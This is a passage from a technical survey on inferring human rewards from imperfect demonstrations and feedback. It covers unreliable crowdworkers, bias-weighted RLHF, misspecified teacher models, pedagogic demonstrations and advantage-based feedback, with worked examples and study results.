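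A worker's β can be negative here, meaning the worker tends to pick the worse option. This creates a further ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the likelihood unchanged. The learner therefore has to assume something about the workers as a group, such as that most of them are honest.

On real data, giving each worker a separate β improved accuracy only slightly over using a single β for everyone. In one data set, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 comparisons of 9,150 faces, judging which of two was older. Separate βs raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 79.0% to 79.2%, but the people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. On a smaller set of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. An older method that assumes each worker flips labels at a fixed rate did slightly better there, at 70.0%.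 The advantage of separate βs was much clearer when the researchers added fake workers who answered at random, always picked the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. As the fakes increased to 44% of all workers, methods that ignored reliability became much worse, while those with separate βs held up well.

One β per teacher can't describe people who are good at different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In the first case, each new teacher knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. In the second, each teacher knew only one portal, and no two teachers knew the same one. Every teacher gave 100 demonstrations.

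Their own method assumes an upper limit on how much reward each teacher loses through mistakes, rather than using β. It keeps every reward function under which all the teachers stay within their limits, then picks the one that most favours the teachers' average behaviour over that of a much worse policy. The baseline was maximum-entropy IRL. The table shows how far the best policy under the true reward falls short of the optimum when both are scored by the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

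| Teachers | Maximum entropy, 1 teacher | Maximum entropy, 20 teachers | Limits on loss, 1 teacher | Limits on loss, 20 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | 0.594 | 0.330 | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows a different portal | 0.564 | 0.550 | 0.389 | 0.043 |

In the second case, nineteen of the twenty teachers walk past any given portal, and the maximum-entropy learner treats this as evidence against using it. With limits on loss, a reward has to satisfy each teacher's limit separately, so the nineteen can't override the one teacher who uses the portal.

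The first case is a weaker test of maximum entropy because Kim and colleagues set β to 1 for every teacher, although the teachers' skills differed widely and the baseline allows a separate β for each. Better βs might have improved the baseline's result in the first case, but they would hardly help in the second, where all the teachers are about equally skilled overall.

A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five simulated teachers knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made mistakes with the rest. The method with limits preferred a fully correct answer to one with at most one mistake in 70% of cases on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. The limits may be unknown in practice, and the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

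*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) handles mixed skill differently, treating each teacher's behaviour as a mixture of good and bad behaviour in proportions that depend on the teacher's overall skill. It also scores individual actions in individual states, which allows for a teacher who is skilled in some situations but not others. The goal is to copy the best policy, so the method does not need to infer the reward.

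### Teachers who are still learning

A teacher's reliability can also change while the learner watches. For example, a driver who has just moved to a town may try several routes before she knows which she prefers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a teacher under two assumptions about how she improves.

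The weaker assumption is that the teacher's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out what she likes best by copying her previous choice, since the observer's total loss exceeds hers by at most a constant. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes the other options. If she takes the same road every day, she may love that road or be indifferent between all the roads.

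The stronger assumption is that the teacher makes Boltzmann choices based on her estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate converges to the true rewards. The observer can then count how often she picks each option and use a known β to convert the logarithms of these shares into rewards. If her average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t choices, so does the observer's, up to a logarithmic factor. The error bound is larger if she almost never picks some options.

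A driver's early choices continue to affect the estimate for some time. Suppose she picks at random between turning left and going round the block for 20 evenings, then goes round three times out of four, as our driver does. After 100 evenings, she has gone round about 70 times. With β at ln 3, the observer estimates that going round is better by 0.77 minutes, when the true figure is 1. After 1,000 evenings, the estimate is 0.98.

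### A separate beta for each comparison

A person may be reliable on most questions but not on those that invite a particular mistake. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore set β separately for each comparison when training a reward model for a language model. A second language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The learner then uses

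β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. A choice that looks biased gets a β near zero and has little influence.

The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. The researchers simulated the human labels, marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of cases. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model gave the unbiased answer after this training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

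| Biased to unbiased labels | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each unbiased one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as we should expect if a fixed β only rescales the reward. Random values also failed, presumably because they reduced the weight of biased and unbiased labels equally. The judge changes the relative weight of the two, as the learner did when it gave the careful teacher's votes more weight.

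Because β depends on which answer the person chose, the result is no longer a likelihood under a model of her choices. Suppose the unbiased answer is better by 2 units, and β would be 0.9 if she chose it and 0.1 if she chose the other. The two choices then get probabilities of 0.86 and 0.45, which add up to more than one, so the method is better understood as a way of weighting the data. Horter and colleagues considered judging the question instead of the answer, which would avoid this problem. They expected worse results, because that would also reduce the weight given to people who avoided the trap.

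The improvement depended almost entirely on how well the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used some correct answers to tune θ and k, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong. The method can therefore recover what people would have preferred only where the judge, or someone checking it, can already detect the mistake.

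## When the model of the teacher is wrong

A Boltzmann teacher errs at random, so her mistakes partly cancel out over many choices. People also repeat the same mistakes because they are impatient, believe something false or never think of the best option. More data then makes the learner more certain of its estimate without correcting the error that these repeated mistakes cause.

### The closest wrong reward

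A woman often leaves her phone in the kitchen, and a household robot watches her look for it. Finding the phone is worth 2 units to her, both rooms are equally far away, and β is 1. On half the evenings the phone rings, so she knows where it is and goes to the kitchen first 88% of the time. On the other evenings she thinks there is a 90% chance it is in the bedroom and a 10% chance it is in the kitchen. The bedroom then seems better to her by (0.9 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.6 units, and she goes there first 83% of the time.

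The robot knows where the phone is and assumes that she does too. If the phone is worth v to her, its model predicts that she will go to the kitchen with probability 1/(1 + exp(−v)). She goes there on 52% of evenings, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of v is 0.1, and the robot concludes that she hardly cares about her phone.

With more data, the average log-likelihood of a candidate reward R approaches

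−(entropy of her real choices) − KL(R)

where KL(R) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between her real choice probabilities and those that the model predicts under R. The entropy is the same for every candidate, so the MLE approaches the reward with the smallest divergence. So does the posterior, because each new observation shifts the log-odds between two candidates, on average, by the difference in their divergences. As with a correct model, the prior's influence fades.

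Suppose the robot starts out thinking that v is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The divergence is 0.38 higher for the true value, 2, than for 0, so the odds typically favour 0 by about 50 to 1 after 10 evenings and about 100,000 to 1 after 30. If the robot instead starts out considering every value equally likely, its 95% credible interval after 100 evenings runs from −0.3 to 0.5.

Which reward is closest also depends on the situations in which the robot watches her:

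| Evenings when the phone rings | Estimated value of the phone |
|---|---|
| None | −1.6 |
| 25% | −0.6 |
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.9 |
| All | 2.0 |

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, call a set of models misspecified if even the closest one has a divergence above zero. By this definition, the robot's model is not misspecified if the phone never rings, because a value of −1.6 predicts her choices perfectly, even though it has the wrong sign. Their paper is about AI agents whose own actions produce the data they learn from, so that a false belief can sustain itself. The same could happen here if the robot has been ringing the phone for her and stops because she doesn't seem to care. It would then see only silent evenings, and its estimate would fall from 0.1 towards −1.6.

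### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate consider a wrong model tolerable if every reward that fits the behaviour under that model agrees with the teacher's true reward, either about the best policy or about the ranking of all policies. A learner with unlimited data that applies the Boltzmann formula to optimal Q-values treats the teacher's most frequent action in each state as the best one. It therefore finds the best policy whenever that action is the best in every state, whatever form her mistakes take. To rank all policies correctly, it generally needs her choices to follow the Boltzmann formula, although it may have β wrong. The woman looking for her phone fails even the weaker condition, that her most frequent action is the best, because on silent evenings she usually goes to the wrong room.

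Any error in the discount factor, however small, can violate both conditions. Suppose a teacher plans with a discount factor of 0.89, but the learner assumes she uses 0.9, which is the correct factor for evaluating her long-run interests. Potential shaping with a factor of 0.89 changes her reward without changing her behaviour, so the learner draws the same conclusion whichever of the shaped rewards she has. But these rewards rank policies differently when the factor is 0.9, so the learner's conclusion must be wrong for some of them.

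For example, the taxi driver who waits at the station or the airport might get a reward of 178 for driving to the airport, −22 for each hour she stays there, −201 for driving back and −1.4 for each hour at the station. Her best plan is to go to the airport and stay there if the discount factor is 0.89, but to stay at the station if it is 0.9. A tiny error in the discount factor, like a small change in transition probabilities, does this much harm only if the rewards are extreme.

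A teacher's false belief about transition probabilities causes the same kind of problem as a real change in those probabilities, such as when traffic lights made the commuter's left turns safer.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about maximum likelihood, but they start with a worst case for continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any record of driving, there could be a driver who behaves as the learner expects, except that under her true reward she strongly favours the recorded angles, to within a minute fraction of a degree. These windows are so narrow that her overall behaviour barely differs from the model. The recorded angles are her most likely actions, yet the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half the largest possible value. However, such a driver would hardly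 ever produce this record, because the windows contain almost none of the probability.

For less contrived teachers, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence here compares the teacher's real choices with the model's predictions under the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. With unlimited data, the reason is simple:

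1. Under the true reward, the model's average log-likelihood falls short of the best achievable by exactly the divergence.
2. The MLE can therefore improve on the true reward by at most that amount.
3. If the log-likelihood curves by at least c everywhere, a reward at distance d from the peak scores at least (c/2)d² below it. So d² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

In the phone example, this bound allows an error of up to 3.6, and the actual error is 1.9.

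The condition on c explains most of the apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate. The log-likelihood is flat in the directions of potential shaping, so c is zero there and the bound gives no guarantee. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data identify a unique reward. The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. In one of Hong and colleagues' small grid worlds, going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between, so the likelihood can have two peaks.

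They also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. These bounds are very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the upper bound is 167. For comparison, the divergence is 4.6 when the model gives a 1% chance to something the teacher always does.

In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually as the learner's model diverged from the teacher's actual behaviour. The simulated teachers were short-sighted, overestimated their control over random events or were still learning the task. The researchers also collected demonstrations of a spacecraft-landing game from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the learner's model moved from near-optimal play towards a model trained to imitate these people, its estimate of the landing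 pad's position improved. But the learner had only one unknown number to infer in each experiment, so the ambiguities behind Skalse and Abate's results could hardly arise.

### Biases that reveal more

A biased teacher can be more informative than a rational one if the learner knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated teachers that departed from perfect planning in eight ways, including optimism, several forms of impatience and loss aversion. On small random problems, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that was more informative than perfect rationality to a learner who knew the bias.

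Their driving example shows how this can happen. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much she valued speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same when they cared little about speed, but overtook by going off the road when they cared a lot.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained (maximum 1.39) | Similarity of approximate MLE to true weights | Return when acting on that estimate |
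|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The information gained is for a Bayesian learner, so short-sightedness helped both kinds of estimator.

A learner that wrongly assumed a Boltzmann teacher did much worse, often worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted teacher may walk to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away, and the Boltzmann learner concludes that the two are worth about the same. A learner that knew the kind of bias often did better than the Boltzmann learner, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong.

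Uncertainty can also make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. A doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease exceeds 10% implicitly considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient were obviously healthy or obviously ill, her decisions would reveal nothing about this trade-off. The paper proves that uncertain decisions can reveal a person's exact preferences even if she does not decide optimally.

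### Options the teacher never considered

Suppose our driver doesn't know about a back road that would take her home in four minutes without a left turn. A learner that assumes she knows about it expects her to use it on 87% of evenings. Since she never does, the learner infers that she dislikes the road. The maximum-likelihood estimate of this dislike is infinite, because a stronger dislike always fits her choices better. A car that acts on this estimate will keep taking a route that is two minutes slower.

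*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied such mistakes in grid worlds with lava. A simulated teacher demonstrated the best route she had considered. A Bayesian learner assumed she had chosen from a different set of routes, then optimised the posterior mean reward. The table shows how much reward this learner lost compared with one that knew the teacher's real options. Reaching the goal was worth 2, and each row averages 24 cases.

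| Learner's list of options | Did the teacher consider the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so at least half of these errors did no harm. The first two rows make the same comparison with the lists swapped. If the teacher would choose the same route from either list, the swap turns a loss into an equal gain, so the two kinds of error cancel out on average.

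The last row includes losses of up to 24.7. In the worst cases, the best route the teacher thought of was worse than every other route on the learner's list. The learner assumed that she had rejected shorter routes with less lava, and inferred that she liked long routes and lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the teacher considered many options, which makes these reversals less likely. But the learner that expected the driver to use the back road had also assumed too many options. When the teacher had not considered the best route, assuming too many options caused a loss on average, even if the learner left out none of the options the teacher had considered.

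### Can behaviour separate reward from bias?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner trying to infer the teacher's bias and intended reward together can't separate them using behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Any reward function can then explain her behaviour, because some planner turns it into exactly those actions. Their proofs use teachers who always act the same way in the same situation, but our driver shows the same problem:

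| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To avoid left turns | Usually picks the better route |
| To make left turns | Usually picks the worse route |
| Nothing | Goes round on three evenings in four out of habit |

The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Their argument runs as follows:

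1. A program that describes a reward and a planner needs only a few more instructions to compute the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward.
2. Given the behaviour, a few more instructions produce an empty explanation, such as "she wants nothing and simply acts like this".
3. So an empty explanation is never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek low rewards also takes only a few instructions. The true reward and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

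The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations take little code. This is plausible, since ordinary languages can apply one function to another, or reverse a sign, in a single line, although one could invent a language that expresses the true explanation in a single symbol, and no agreed definition excludes such languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the empty ones. They point out that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about which choices are rational. But if people really do pursue goals imperfectly, describing their goals and flaws might be the shortest way to describe their behaviour. The true explanation would then be about as complex as the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity still couldn't single it out. The argument about opposite rewards doesn't depend on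 the conjecture.

The easiest premise to reject is that the learner can observe only behaviour. The paper itself describes a poker player who calls a bet. She might want to win and think she has the better hand, or she might want to flatter her opponent by losing and think he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would reveal which is correct.

People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. The Boltzmann model includes one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose what is better for them. The result therefore allows reward inference, but only with some assumption of this kind.

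### Modelling or learning the bias

One approach is to model specific biases and infer their strength along with the reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this with Bayesian inference for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of t loses value in proportion to 1/(1 + kt). If k is 0.2 per day, $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (15.3 against 14.3). Thirty days later the preference reverses, because the $100 is available immediately and the $110, still a day away, is worth 91.7.

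A person who discounts hyperbolically might set out for a healthy lunch but give in and stop at a bakery on the way, then take a longer route the next day to avoid it. A Boltzmann learner has to treat one of these choices as a mistake. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both by a temptation she would rather resist.

People also simplify their plans. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a taxi driver who reaches some destinations by first driving to a familiar place nearby. Standard Bayesian IRL attributes the detour to rewards along it. The paper's method instead sums the probabilities of all the combinations of familiar routes and single steps that could have produced the drive. It inferred the rewards accurately where the standard method failed, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the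 number of places.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models false beliefs that come from forgetting. Its simulated user acts sensibly on a decaying memory, like someone who forgets where they left their phone and searches the wrong rooms. By tracking many possible memories at once, an assistant could estimate the user's rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps in a maze. This helped it decide whether to offer a reminder or tell the user what to do. But the assistant already knew the maze, the type of memory failure and what the user wanted, so these results don't show that the method can also infer an unknown reward.

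Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the teacher's planner from data with a neural network. They assumed that the teacher plans in the same way across many similar tasks, and they gave the learner either some tasks with known rewards or a planner that initially acted optimally. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that each learner earned in simulated grid worlds, first averaged over 12 kinds of teacher and then for a teacher with hyperbolic discounting. The last column shows how often each learner predicted that teacher's actions in new grids.

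| How the learner models the teacher | Reward, all teachers | Reward, impatient teacher | Actions predicted, impatient teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes she is optimal | 67% | 86% | 60% |
| Assumes she is Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 59% |
| Learns from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 91% | 59% |
| Learns, starting from an optimal planner | 86% | 88% | 62% |
| Learns from scratch | 3% | 3% | 71% |

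The learner that started from scratch predicted the teacher best but earned almost nothing. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and it shows that accurate predictions do not prove that the inferred reward is accurate. The other two learned planners beat both fixed assumptions on average. However, the neural network was only an approximate planner. For the impatient teacher, an exact planner that ignored her impatience earned 96%, more than any learner in the table.

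### Finding and limiting the damage

The simplest sign of a wrong model is that the teacher makes a choice the model gives zero probability, such as a route missing from the learner's list. Freedman and colleagues suggest the learner should then fall back on a safe policy. A Boltzmann model gives every listed option some probability, so for choices on the list, the learner has to look for patterns in the model's errors instead.

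In the phone example, the robot predicts that the woman will go to the kitchen on 52% of evenings, whether or not the phone rings. The real figures are 88% and 17%. A maximum-likelihood learner can check for this error by fitting ringing and silent evenings separately. Over 100 evenings, this raises the log-likelihood by about 28, when chance alone would raise it by about 0.5. A Bayesian learner can simulate records from its posterior and check whether they ever show such a large difference between ringing and silent evenings. Both tests require someone to suspect that ringing matters, and neither can detect the error if the phone never rings.

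A Bayesian learner can also update more weakly, by raising the likelihood to a power between zero and one. With a power of 0.1, 100 evenings count as ten, and the robot's credible interval widens to run from −1.1 to 1.3. Weaker updating does not move the peak of the likelihood, so the interval still excludes the true value, 2, and the MLE stays the same. A good prior would pull the Bayesian estimate in the right direction.

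Discounting only the unreliable evidence is more promising. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* looks for features that a person handled inconsistently in her demonstrations. It discards what it inferred about those features, keeps the rest of its posterior, and asks her to compare options that differ in the discarded features. In simulation, this improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. But the check could miss a mistake she makes consistently, because it would look just like a preference.

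Both estimators can use a wider model that includes the bias. If the robot treats the woman's belief about the phone's location as an unknown, it can learn from ringing evenings that the phone is worth 2 to her, and then from silent evenings that she gives the kitchen a 10% chance. Without ringing evenings, the data determine only the product of the phone's value and her confidence about where it is. Many combinations of the two then share the same maximum likelihood, including one in which she knows where the phone is and wants to avoid it. A Bayesian learner can give that combination a low prior probability because people usually want to find their phones, but it cannot test this normative assumption with silent evenings, however many it observes.

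## Teachers who choose examples in order to teach

People who know that a learner is watching often act differently from someone who isn't trying to teach, such as the woman looking for her phone. A parent who shows a child how to tie shoes moves slowly and exaggerates the important steps. A learner that takes this for ordinary shoe-tying may wrongly conclude that the parent prefers big loops.

### Doing and showing

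Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model a teacher who picks demonstrations for what an observer would learn from them. The model builds up as follows:

1. Someone who is only doing the task follows the Boltzmann formula, which gives each demonstration d a probability under each reward R.
2. A literal observer assumes that the teacher is only doing the task. It applies Bayes' rule and arrives at a posterior, P_obs(R | d).
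3. Someone who is showing the task knows the true reward R and prefers demonstrations that would make this observer believe in it:

P_show(d | R) = P_obs(R | d)^α / Σ P_obs(R | d′)^α

The sum runs over all the demonstrations d′ she could give. A larger α means that she more reliably picks the most instructive one.

Suppose a teacher walks across a grid to an exit, and a blue tile lies on the direct path. Going round the tile takes two extra steps, which cost her 0.5 each, and β is 1. The tile is worth nothing to her, but the observer thinks it could be a second goal worth 2 or a hazard worth −2. If she were only doing the task, she would walk straight over the tile 73% of the time. But that would leave a literal observer thinking that the tile is probably a goal. If α is 5, she makes the detour 81% of the time to rule this out. The table shows what a learner concludes from the detour:

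| The blue tile is | Prior | Likelihood, literal | Posterior, literal | Likelihood, teacher-aware | Posterior, teacher-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | 45% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| Neutral | 45% | 0.27 | 56% | 0.81 | 78% |
| A hazard | 10% | 0.73 | 34% | 1.00 | 21% |

The literal Bayesian learner partly infers what the teacher means, but it also comes to rate a harmless tile as three times as likely to be a hazard. A literal maximum-likelihood learner misreads the detour completely and concludes that the tile is a hazard. A learner that models the teacher as teaching does better if it has a prior. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is still that the tile is a hazard, because a teacher would almost certainly walk round a real hazard too.

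The formula ignores the reward the teacher gives up by taking the detour. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) includes this loss by giving the teacher the ordinary reward for each step plus κ times the rise in the observer's belief in the true reward. She plans ahead for how that belief will change, so crossing the same tiles several times can be worthwhile.

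### How people teach

In the first experiment of *Showing versus doing*, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals on a small grid. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while the teaching group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their path. On trials where the choice of path could help distinguish the goals, the teaching group took the clearer path an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The teaching group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, although the model had not predicted this.

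In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. Those who were teaching walked over a wider variety of safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. The two groups won about the same number of points.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a literal maximum-likelihood algorithm, which recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths. They restricted the tile rewards to zero or negative values. Without this limit, the algorithm could have inferred from repeated visits to a safe tile that the tile had a positive reward.

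People also learned more from these paths. In the 2018 study, new participants each watched one of the 464 recorded paths and judged which colours were safe. Their odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high if the path came from someone who was teaching. Telling participants that the person was trying to teach them raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from better demonstrations rather than from interpreting them differently.

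### A posterior inside the likelihood

A teacher-aware learner has to work out what a literal observer would conclude from each demonstration the teacher could have given. Its likelihood therefore contains a posterior, which requires a prior. Even a maximum-likelihood learner needs one, although it is the prior the teacher attributes to her observer. The choice of prior can matter a great deal. If the teacher on the grid thought her observer considered all three possibilities equally likely, she would make the detour only 13% of the time.

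With a short list of candidate rewards, a maximum-likelihood learner can calculate P_show for each and pick the highest. With continuous reward weights, the posterior inside the formula is usually too hard to compute. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, replace it with the learner's current estimate. Each round of their method goes like this:

1. The learner reports how it currently scores each of about 20 examples.
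2. The teacher picks the example that she expects to move the learner's estimate closest to the truth.
3. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step to make the chosen example more probable.
4. It takes an extra step to make the teacher's choice of that example more probable, using a Boltzmann model of how she chooses.

The extra step is proportional to the gradient for the chosen example minus the average gradient over the batch, where each example is weighted by how likely the teacher was to pick it. The learner thus also learns from the examples the teacher passed over. Yuan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this learner makes at least as much progress per round as one that skips step 4.

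In Yuan and colleagues' IRL test, the learner had to find 64 rewards on an eight-by-eight map, and each example was a square with an arrow showing which way to go. With the same simulated teacher, the teacher-aware learner improved much faster than an ordinary one. They then asked people to teach on smaller maps by choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner did better than the ordinary one on all five maps, although it gained less than it had from the simulated teacher.

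The advantage disappeared when the teacher chose arrows at random, probably because the learner treated uninformative choices as informative. But a learner could still make good progress when the teacher always picked the least helpful example, provided it modeled her as doing so. The method therefore depends more on an accurate model of how the teacher chooses than on her being helpful.

### Is it safer to take the teacher literally?

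Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to take a teacher's behaviour literally or to read a lesson into ordinary behaviour. In their example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person use the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses the pavement half the time, whereas a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts out undecided and assumes the person isn't teaching gives a probability of two thirds to the grass being off limits. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is off limits, and it is wrong whenever the person didn't mind the grass and just happened to use the pavement.

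They prove a general ranking for situations in which both sides share the same payoff:

teaching person, aware robot ≥ teaching person, literal robot ≥ ordinary person, literal robot ≥ ordinary person, aware robot

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot gives the best response to the kind of person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well as a non-teacher when working with a literal robot. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. But the ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, so a teacher-aware robot could still do better on average if most people are teaching.

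Milli and Dragan tested this on the coloured-tile paths. Both robots used the posterior mode under a flat prior, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. As expected, the teacher-aware robot did badly with people who weren't teaching. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teacher-aware robot did better than the literal robot when simulated people followed the teaching model exactly.

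One reason is that people vary. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In a simulation with this mixture, the teacher-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. An accuracy of 90% would still have been higher than the literal robot's, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

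A model that mixed teaching and ordinary behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but it didn't make the robot's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example, in which one of two models assigns nine observations four times the probability that the other does, but assigns their true causes a lower joint posterior probability (0.125 versus 0.148). The better predictor is more accurate about observations that identify their cause anyway, but less accurate about the ambiguous ones.

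A learner can also treat the teacher's strategy as unknown. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives an example in which a person points to a screw that counts as short, and a robot sorts the rest. If the person tends to choose the longest short screw, the robot learns roughly where the boundary is. If the person chooses at random, the robot learns only that the boundary lies somewhere above that screw. A robot that kept a joint posterior over boundaries and strategies made fewer mistakes than one that assumed one strategy or the other. In one test, 90% of simulated users pointed to a borderline screw, but the robot with the joint posterior expected only half to do so. Over time, it still made fewer mistakes than a robot that assumed all users would point to a borderline screw.

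This approach requires behaviour that reveals whether someone is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) simulated an observer that was uncertain whether people were teaching. The observer assigned a higher probability of intentional teaching to the teaching group's paths than to the other group's.

### Praise, criticism and silence

Teachers also adapt their praise and criticism to the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog behaved badly, fairly well or well in the first two rounds. In the third it always took a safe but slow route. People rated every step from −50 to 50, and the table shows their average rating for the first step of the third round:

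| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Fairly good | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step was the same in all three cases, so no fixed reward for it can explain both the praise and the criticism. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q and V are the value functions of the learner's current policy, not the optimal one. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. The middle action has an advantage of about 1 when the learner usually picks the worst action, and about −1 when it usually picks the best. Praise for a good action also fades as the learner adopts it, because the action is then no better than what the learner usually does.

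A learner could infer a reward from such feedback by applying the two-option Boltzmann formula to the advantage. But potential shaping changes Q and V by the same amount, leaving the advantage unchanged, so even unlimited feedback of this kind could not determine the shaping. COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly, without inferring a reward. It converges to a locally optimal policy if the feedback equals the advantage. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

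TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as samples of a reward, learned only three of the five, and praise could make it abandon a correct behaviour. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot moved, because the smaller reward had lowered its estimate of how good staying still was.

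Bayesian policy shaping, which Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats each comment as evidence about whether an action is right. (MacGlashan and colleagues use "policy shaping" for something else, the habit of praising an improvement and later criticising the same action.) If the teacher's comments are correct with probability C, and praise for an action outnumbers criticism by n, the probability that the action is right is

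Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + (1 − C)ⁿ)

This assumes even odds at the start. If C is 0.8, the probability is 80% after one word of praise and 94% after two. A maximum-likelihood learner would accept the action after one.

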